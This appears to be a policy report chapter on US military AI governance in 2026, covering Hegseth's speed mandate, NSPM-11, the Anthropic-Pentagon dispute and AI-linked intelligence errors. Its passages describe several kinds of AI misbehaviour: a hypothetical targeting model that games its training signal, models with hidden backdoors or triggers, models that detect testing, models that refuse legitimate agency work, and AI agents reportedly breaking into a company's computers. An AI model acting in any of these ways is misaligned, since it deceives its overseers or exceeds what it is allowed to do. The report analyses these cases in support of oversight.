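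Orders to hurry do not always produce speed. The seven projects had six months, until July, to give their first demonstrations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth did not define alignment in the strategy. His AI office defines it broadly, in terms of human preferences and values. Under either that definition or the narrow one, he was telling officials to accept some AI systems that do not fully do what people want.

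Hegseth may have been using "alignment" to mean agreement between offices, as officials often do. The strategy also orders the AI office to make sure that existing policy "aligns" with it. He used nearly the same sentence in a January speech at SpaceX. As quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), it comes just after a complaint about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". In that setting, imperfect alignment could mean that some committees have not yet agreed. The technical meaning seems likelier in a strategy about AI models, but the text does not make clear which he meant.

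Even if Hegseth meant alignment in the technical sense, his sentence could be true without justifying less testing. Suppose the Pentagon risks losing $3 billion from delay and $1 billion from imperfect alignment. Delay is then the greater risk, but another month of testing would still be worthwhile if it added $50 million to the cost of delay and prevented $200 million in expected harm from misalignment. Officials have to compare the costs and benefits of each extra test, and the sentence doesn't help them do that. The 30-day target and the waivers matter more than the sentence because they reduce the time for testing, whatever Hegseth meant by alignment.

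The Navy adopted the same trade-off in August 2026, in a strategy that also covers the Marine Corps. According to The Decoder, the strategy's main measure is "Mean Time to Effect", the time between capturing new data and acting on it. An "AI War Council" is to approve in advance how the rules on data sharing, classification and deployment will change in wartime. Making those decisions in peacetime could be safer than improvising them during a war, if someone tests the results.

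The Navy also wants language models and AI agents on warships and with Marine units, where they must keep working when an enemy jams communications. If a ship is cut off, its crew cannot ask the model's developer for help and analysts ashore cannot watch the model for odd behaviour, so the crew would have to notice and correct any misalignment themselves.

### The White House's assurance rules

In its June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House made assurance one of four "pillars" of national security AI, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. The table gives the memorandum's definitions of the four qualities that systems must have, with examples of how a system for finding missile launchers might lack them.

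| Quality | White House definition, in brief | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | The system misses launchers in ordinary photographs |
| Robustness | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | Snow or smoke confuses the system |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | The system has learned to look for fuel trucks instead |
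| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Operators cannot see its errors in time to stop a strike |

Steerability is a demanding standard because it concerns a system's internal behaviour, which nobody can yet fully inspect in a large model. The White House set no threshold, so agencies will have to decide how much evidence of steerability is enough.

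It did order agencies to prioritise research into technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gave White House officials 90 days to plan secure computing facilities and a range for testing national security AI. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to draw up standard testing methods and, with other departments, a joint strategy for managing AI risks.

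The assurance pillar also requires that no company be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without government approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off a military system during a war. But a company that found misalignment in a model already in service would need approval to fix it, and slow approval would leave the fault in place.

Two former officials assessed the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. In his reading, agencies must test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. The Biden administration had relied on voluntary testing through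 a civilian standards body, whereas the new policy brings testing inside the national security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy.

Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. The first criticism is slightly too broad, because the White House did assign particular tasks, such as the testing methods, to named officials. The memorandum also could not appropriate money, since only Congress can do that. But nobody has overall charge of assurance, while the people running the projects in Hegseth's strategy must account for their speed every month, so delays in deployment will be raised with officials sooner than delays in testing.

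The president outranks Hegseth, and NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to make its policies comply. Two months later, the Navy's strategy still repeated Hegseth's trade-off. The Navy may have kept an old passage, since it had worked on the strategy for more than a year, or its leaders may have seen no conflict with NSPM-11.

### What Congress requires

The Barrier Removal Board has no power over laws. Congress has passed most of its AI legislation since late 2022 through the annual defence bill, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has nearly two dozen AI provisions. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) examines the most important of them.

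Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to set up a team, led by the head of its AI office, that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and ethical principles. Congress did not mention alignment, though the team could include it among the tests. The framework is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The second deadline falls almost two years after Hegseth set his 30-day target, so the armed forces could adopt and retire several generations of models before any assessment is required.

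The requirement to assess major systems also covers only those with at least 500 users a year, and it excludes systems used solely for research and testing. A powerful hacking model used by 50 specialists would not need an assessment under this requirement, although losing control of it could be far more serious than losing control of a widely used office assistant.

Section 1535 requires a steering committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to write a policy for evaluating and governing AI systems that approach or reach human-level ability across many fields. The committee must also recommend technical safeguards and study what rivals are doing. Congress gave it no staff or budget, and required it only to meet every three months and report by the end of January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy senior officials may hand the work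 to subordinates who write a report and avoid the hard disagreements. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans for the committee, which may have helped keep it among the department's priorities.

Two other sections relate to alignment less directly. Section 6603 concerns AI in the intelligence agencies, where outsiders can see even less of what happens. Section 1513 requires security standards for military AI, including protection against tampering with models and their training data. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) notes that an attacker could make a model pursue goals that commanders didn't intend, so good security also prevents some misalignment. Under section 1513, the Pentagon must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefits of reducing security risks.

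The table shows the main deadlines in Hegseth's strategy, the White House memorandum and the act.

| Task | Deadline | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the steering committee on advanced AI | 1 April 2026 | None by 30 June that it existed |
| Set up the model assessment team | 1 June 2026 | Unclear |
| Give first demonstrations of pace-setting projects | 9 July 2026 | Missed |
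| Update the autonomous weapons directive | 3 September 2026 | No report of a new version |
| Submit standard testing methods for review | 3 October 2026 | Unclear |
| Report to Congress on advanced AI | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assess major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

The only deadline the Pentagon clearly missed concerned speed. It may have met some of the others without telling the public, since the law does not require it to announce the steering committee and some of the testing methods may be secret. Basumallik and colleagues do not think the silence about the committee is necessarily worrying, but a committee that started late would have time for only three or four meetings before its report.

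### Who does the testing

Since 1983 the Pentagon has had an office that oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions and reports to Congress independently of the services that want the weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that it had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services still run most tests themselves, so the cut may not reduce the number of tests, but it leaves fewer independent experts to check them while AI models are adding to the work.

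The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials for a review published in October 2026. Each was helping to build a weapon or tool that used AI for tasks such as identifying targets. According to NPR, six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

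Most of the ten officials had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten officials are also too few to represent the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The review is better evidence about staffing. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. The department accepted the GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage, but had not acted on it by 22 October.

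The White House's standard of controllability begins with the ability to monitor a system, so a project that does not plan to monitor its system will have trouble meeting the standard. These answers are therefore evidence of a gap between the rules and practice, though they don't show how much risk the gap creates.

### Autonomous weapons

The rule closest to an alignment requirement for weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies. Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but section 1061 of the 2026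 defence act requires the department to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the right amount of judgement depends on the situation and that operators need not be in constant control. A defence official described a stricter rule to NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), saying that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

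The definitions also leave hard cases open. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose. It is also unclear how the directive applies to AI agents that recommend a plan of attack but don't fire weapons. The House of Representatives' draft of the next defence act would extend the directive to planning and target selection. One analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said this would be a "big change".

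NSPM-11 required an updated directive by 3 September 2026 and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. A week after the president signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement (Gallego 2026). A late update might reflect more careful work or simple delay. The 2023 version remains in force until the Pentagon replaces it.

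Meanwhile, Hegseth has set a firm date for using more autonomous weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone programmes. It is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a Pentagon memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A command of this type needs approval from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation.

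### AI in daily use and in the Iran war

Most military use of AI is much less dangerous than this. GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, half the people it is meant to serve, and many used it for routine office work. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said a report to Congress that would have taken staff 200 hours took five with AI. A mistake in such a report could mislead Congress, but people have time to find and correct it.

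The stakes were much higher in the 2026 war with Iran, when the American headquarters for the Middle East used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry report that it generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven for a peak pace of 5,000 targets in one day.

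At 1,000 targets a day, a new one appears every 86 seconds. If 20 officers were always on duty to review them, each would have about 29 minutes per target. At 5,000 a day, each would have less than six minutes. How many people reviewed the targets is not public, and planners may have studied many of them before the war. But as the number of targets rises, the time for each one shrinks unless the number of reviewers grows too.

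A misaligned targeting model might also be hard to detect by reviewing one target at a time. Suppose it scored well in training whenever analysts could confirm a strike's success from photographs. It might learn to favour buildings, whose destruction is easy to see, over more important targets that are harder to photograph. Each recommendation could look reasonable, and the bias would appear only in a comparison of thousands of recommendations. There is no public evidence that Claude did this in Iran, but monitoring has to cover patterns across many decisions as well as single ones to catch such a bias.

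In October 2026, Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a Senate bill that would give the Pentagon more information about models already in use. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to describe their security practices and disclose cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or taken unprompted autonomous actions. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that it was material.

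The bill addresses misalignment more directly than section 1533, because its reporting rules cover what models do after deployment. But the companies would largely decide which behaviour was material, and therefore when the seven days began. A company might also know little about versions of its models that the Pentagon trained further on secret data, so the Pentagon would have to monitor those itself.

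### The case for speed

Supporters of Hegseth's approach point out that adversaries are adopting military AI too. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia deployed an autonomous munition, the V2U, in February 2025. The Decoder cites a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests, which include AI for unmanned combat vehicles and for finding targets on land, at sea and in space. China's military may be far from having what it requests, but a defence ministry cannot safely assume that its rivals will fail to get what they want.

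The old procedures were also slow. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Pentagon for testing too little, but they think the barriers it removed should have gone long ago. They add that the traditional practice of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely does not suit AI models that change constantly. Delay can even reduce safety, because if a new model is better aligned than the one it replaces, the less aligned model stays in use until the new one is approved.

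Finally, field use reveals faults that testers miss. Hegseth wants operators' feedback within days instead of years. Suppose a model makes a certain obvious mistake once in 10,000 uses. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.5 million daily users made one request a day, the mistake would occur about 150 times a day, and the developers would soon hear about it. A test with 1,000 requests would have about a 10 percent chance of finding it.

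This argument is much weaker for targeting. A fault that affected one strike in 10,000 would probably have occurred only once or twice in the whole Iran campaign, and each time it might have killed people. Field use also does little to reveal misalignment that operators can't recognise. Kane and Chaudhry think haste can also be self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then work around it.

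The Pentagon could address much of this by adopting office tools quickly and testing targeting systems for longer, but Hegseth's 30-day target doesn't distinguish between them. Section 1533 requires levels of assessment based on the risk of each use, though Congress gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop them.

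## Do military buyers reward or punish careful developers?

A government that trains few models can still influence alignment through its purchasing terms. Suppose a defence ministry scores two planning assistants out of 100.

| | Careful developer | Fast developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 85 | 88 |
| Speed of delivery | 60 | 95 |
| Evidence of alignment | 90 | 40 |
| Average of ability and speed | 72.5 | 91.5 |
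| Average of all three | 78.3 | 74.3 |

A careful developer beats a faster one if the ministry gives evidence of alignment the same weight as ability and speed, but loses if the ministry ignores that evidence. In the Department of War's January strategy, Hegseth named his 30-day delivery target and "objectivity" as the two primary criteria for buying models, and did not include evidence of alignment.

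### What the contracts demand

Hegseth gave his officials until 8 July 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wanted models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military work. Under the clause, a developer can still spend as much on alignment as before, but if it knows its model is unreliable at some task, it can no longer forbid that task and can only warn against it.

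Hegseth also barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for objectivity. A good benchmark could help alignment by exposing a model that slants its intelligence reports. He named diversity programmes and "social ideology" as his targets, but did not explain how officials should distinguish such tuning from ordinary safety training, which also adjusts a model towards certain values.

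The White House's June memorandum, NSPM-11, forbids suppliers to disable or alter military systems without approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy, even where the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Assurance is part of that policy, so an agency could in principle use the termination order against a company that kept supplying models nobody could steer. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the government to turn the policy into contract requirements. But the order came three months after the Pentagon barred Anthropic over its usage limits, so contractors will probably take the order as a warning about such limits.

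### The dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026, the Pentagon rewarded Anthropic, a developer known for caution. Its model Claude was the first frontier model on classified American networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). Judge Rita Lin writes in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

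In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its head, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that these limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In public he called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

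The Pentagon's case was about who has authority over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit, which he called "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes a milder argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks commanders face too much uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses.

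On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave it three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use by invoking the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

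The law Hegseth first used defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael wrote the four-page justification on 2 March, after the announcement. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. On 4 March he emailed Amodei a draft contract with the message "I think we are very close here".

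OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo published by The Information, a technology news site, Amodei reportedly dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater". He was judging a rival that had just gained from his company's loss. A safety layer is usually software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. It is a stronger limit than a contract clause only if it can block requests rather than just record them. The military version of Claude had a monitor that scored requests for risk but could not block them or show Anthropic the scores.

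Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Suspends the government's measures |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Declines to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Rules that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism |
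| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upholds the designation under the second law, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the question of whether the Pentagon could trust the company. Judge Gregory Katsas, in Washington, thought doubt on that point was enough, writing that officials had good reason to fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing security work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

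The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. It missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into too many systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*. At the start of December, the Pentagon still excluded Anthropic and the case was unresolved.

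Parts of the government kept working with the company. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it.

### Usage limits and alignment

Anthropic protects against misbehaviour in three ways: training that aligns the model, software that monitors for harmful activity, and a usage policy that customers agree to. The Pentagon's demand concerned the usage policy. For the military, that policy was only a written promise, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

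The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is weak evidence that the American state rejects alignment. Hegseth wanted the right to decide how to use Claude, which is different from wanting a model that ignores its instructions. Even if Claude had been perfectly aligned with its military operators, Anthropic would still have objected to mass surveillance, and the Pentagon would still have objected to Anthropic's limit on it.

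The two subjects do overlap. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because the model was not ready, so a perfectly reliable model would have removed much of his objection. He also feared that a surveillance system might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which could be an alignment failure. When Anthropic warned about its own product, the Pentagon insisted on making the final decision, though that doesn't show it planned to ignore the warning.

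The Pentagon's fears were also partly about alignment. Its lawyers argued, in a filing that Judge Lin quotes, that Anthropic could secretly change Claude's behavior before delivering it, to suit the company's moral views. Such a model would pursue its developer's objectives instead of its operator's. At the appeal hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

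Those worries are reasonable, but they apply to every large model. Replacing Claude with other opaque models does little to address them unless the Pentagon also examines the replacements. Judge Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why testing before deployment would miss hidden biases. Alignment researchers could have supplied a reason, since models with hidden triggers have passed standard safety tests. But if the Pentagon had made that argument, it would have had to demand better evidence from all its suppliers.

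### The price of saying no

The designation raised the cost of refusing the Pentagon far above the value of a contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, because contractors might stop working with it too. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. If a similar developer stood to lose $2 billion, a 10 percent chance of designation would mean an expected loss of $200 million, as much as Anthropic's agreement was worth.

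Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. In October, 17 former national security officials from both parties told the appeals court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reports. All of them supported Anthropic, and fears stated in legal briefs don't prove that a company has kept quiet about a fault.

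The most worrying possibility is that developers will stop giving unwelcome warnings. Suppose a company finds that its targeting model sometimes invents reasons for its choices. It will report the fault if it expects thanks, but if it expects a public denunciation, it may describe the fault vaguely or wait for the next version. Liability law encourages disclosure by favouring contractors that report known dangers. The government could strengthen that incentive by promising not to hold such reports against a supplier.

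The dispute may have had less effect than it seems. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that none of the Pentagon's many other suppliers had ever raised the same concerns. If he was right, most of them were unwilling to say no even before he punished anyone for it.

### When is a refusal a defect?

Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose legitimate work resembles what the model was trained to refuse. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

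For that agency the refusals were a defect. But a military model should refuse to give secret documents to someone without clearance, or to carry out a strike that a junior officer has no authority to order, because its operators intend it to refuse. A refusal that the Pentagon knows about and has approved is a control, while one that the developer added secretly is what Katsas feared, even if the developer's motives were good.

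Agencies could make this distinction under NSPM-11, because it forbids only changes made without the government's knowledge and approval. Its definition of steerability also doesn't specify which objectives a model should have, so they could include respect for the chain of command. A developer could list every refusal it has trained into a model, and the Pentagon could accept or reject each one.

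Developers will train for whichever benchmark score wins contracts, and a crude benchmark would rank a reckless model above a careful one. Suppose testers give two models 1,000 requests, of which 30 come from people without proper authority. The careful model refuses those 30 and, by mistake, 10 legitimate requests. The reckless model answers everything. If testers count answers, the careful model scores 96 percent and the reckless one 100 percent. If they count correct decisions, the careful model scores 99 percent and the reckless one 97 percent.

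### More suppliers

The Pentagon relied heavily on Claude for classified work before its May agreements with seven companies. NSPM-11 has since required agencies to quickly bring in models from several suppliers.

Having several suppliers can make it easier to withdraw a bad model, because an office that already has a tested alternative can switch much sooner than one that doesn't. The Pentagon wanted Claude gone, but removing it took about seven months from the March order. If officials had instead discovered in March that Claude was misaligned, they would have faced the same choice between running a system they distrusted and stopping work that depended on it.

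But more suppliers also mean more testing. Suppose each of seven companies releases a model every two months, and a team needs three weeks to test one. Testing all 42 releases would take 126 weeks of work a year, more than two teams could do. One company's six releases would take 18 weeks. If the Pentagon does not hire more testers, each model will get less attention, and the 30-day target leaves little time for models to wait their turn. Vincent describes a fast-tracked migration away from Claude that coincided with the first wide use of models tuned for military work, though there is no public evidence that officials cut tests to finish it.

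Competition also weakens a developer's ability to prevent an unsafe use. If seven suppliers each independently have a 70 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one will agree is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92 percent. The final safeguard is then the Pentagon's judgement. Having more suppliers leads to more care only if the Pentagon compares how well aligned their models are, and at present it mainly compares speed and usefulness.

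### Buying on evidence of alignment

A buyer could require evidence about training as well as test results. The developer would describe what behavior it rewarded, where the model found ways to cheat, and what it did about them. In the example of the system that learned to look for fuel trucks, ordinary tests showed nothing wrong, but a record of the training pictures would have shown a truck beside nearly every launcher. Companies will resist handing over trade secrets, so government evaluators might have to inspect the records on the developer's premises.

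Some independent evaluation already happens. Before the Pentagon approved a new Claude model, Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies tested it with prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with people's answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. The Pentagon could add tests for deception and reward hacking, and repeat them after any further training on military data. Judge Lin found that an installed Claude model does not change until a new one replaces it, so each result would apply to a known version. Evaluators would still need to retest the model if the Pentagon gave it new tools, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

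The third requirement would be at least two unrelated suppliers, as CNAS recommends. Suppose one model checks another's work and misses 20 percent of its serious errors. If a second checker also misses 20 percent, only 4 percent would get past both, provided their mistakes are independent. But if both were trained on the same flawed data, the second might catch none of the errors the first missed. A buyer with seven contracts might therefore still lack independent checks, and would need to ask how each model was made.

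NSPM-11 could allow a company to keep a role after an agency has ended its contracts, because the permitted exceptions include arrangements for test and evaluation. An agency could use that company's model to check other models without letting it run operations. For Anthropic, the Pentagon would also have to allow this under the separate supply chain designation.

A minimum standard for alignment would work better than a score that the buyer averages with everything else, because averaging would let a developer make up for poor alignment by delivering faster. The Pentagon could keep its 30-day target by requiring developers to give evaluators their models well before public release. A company that wanted to win on speed would then have a reason to start safety checks early.

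## Have accidents made Washington more careful?

Armed forces sometimes correct themselves after an accident, as American commanders did in 2003 when they stopped using Patriot missile systems that had shot down friendly aircraft. Two AI failures in 2026 gave the American government similar chances to learn. In the spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Because the first failure happened inside the armed forces and the second at a company, the government's reactions can show whether officials are as strict with themselves as with others.

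### The Chinese ship

The public learned of the ship incident months later, on 18 September, from CNN. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote that the false report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and immediately caused alarm. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which both quote the CNN article, give the sequence:

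1. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters for American special forces in that region, asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.
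4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and planes were in the air.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off.

CNN relied on four unnamed people, who all described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said an armed party was preparing to board, and two said planes were in the air. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment. The news agency AFP also asked Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, but got no immediate answer, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not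 find out what the ship was really carrying. The account is credible because all four people agree on the main point, but none spoke on the record.

China might have answered a boarding with protests rather than force. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, and the dispute did not lead to fighting. Intelligence agencies were making this kind of mistake long before chatbots. But the *Yinhe* dispute lasted weeks, so both governments had time to arrange an inspection. In 2026 American forces were about to board before anyone had properly checked the claim.

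The chatbot gave a wrong answer, the analyst believed it, and the military began to act on it. The system was unreliable and people used it hastily, but nothing in CNN's account suggests that it was misaligned and pursuing an objective of its own. However, the checks needed to catch such errors would also have to catch a misaligned model's false answers, which might be harder to spot.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers know that a chatbot's answer may be a guess, but the same guess formatted as an intelligence report looks like the work of trained analysts. Suppose chatbots draft one in five alarming reports, and 60 percent of those are right, compared with 95 percent of the ones analysts write. Overall, 88 percent are then right. A commander who can't tell the two kinds apart and still assumes 95 percent expects 5 errors in every hundred reports and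 gets 12. Labelling the AI-assisted reports would let officials focus their checks on the ones most likely to be wrong.

Officials did catch the error, which counts in favour of human review. But one late catch doesn't show how many other errors get through. If such checks find half of all false reports, commanders act on the other half.

### What the armed forces did next

The Pentagon's silence makes it hard to tell whether it changed its procedures. It may have quietly restricted chatbots in intelligence work, or ordered analysts to say when they have used one. In public, its leaders kept emphasising speed. In August the Navy repeated Hegseth's judgement that slowness is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The same month Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said AI had sped up intelligence work enough to make once-impossible missions possible, according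 to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He also warned that false digital information was undermining leaders' confidence. He blamed hostile users of AI, although an American analyst had produced false information a few months earlier without any help from an enemy.

What one command learns may also fail to reach the others. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that most posts in the office overseeing responsible AI use across the Pentagon were still empty in February, shortly before the ship incident.

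Some of the pressure for a correction came from Congress. Days after CNN's story, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general, the watchdogs within government departments, unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that the senators also asked about any undisclosed serious targeting failures. They blamed a Pentagon strategy that treats governance as an obstacle, and the administration's decision to revoke Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. As members of the minority party, they could not compel an investigation.

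Their letter cited a second case, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data for a strike at Minab in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If he is right, the armed forces were adding AI to a process that already had too few people to check it.

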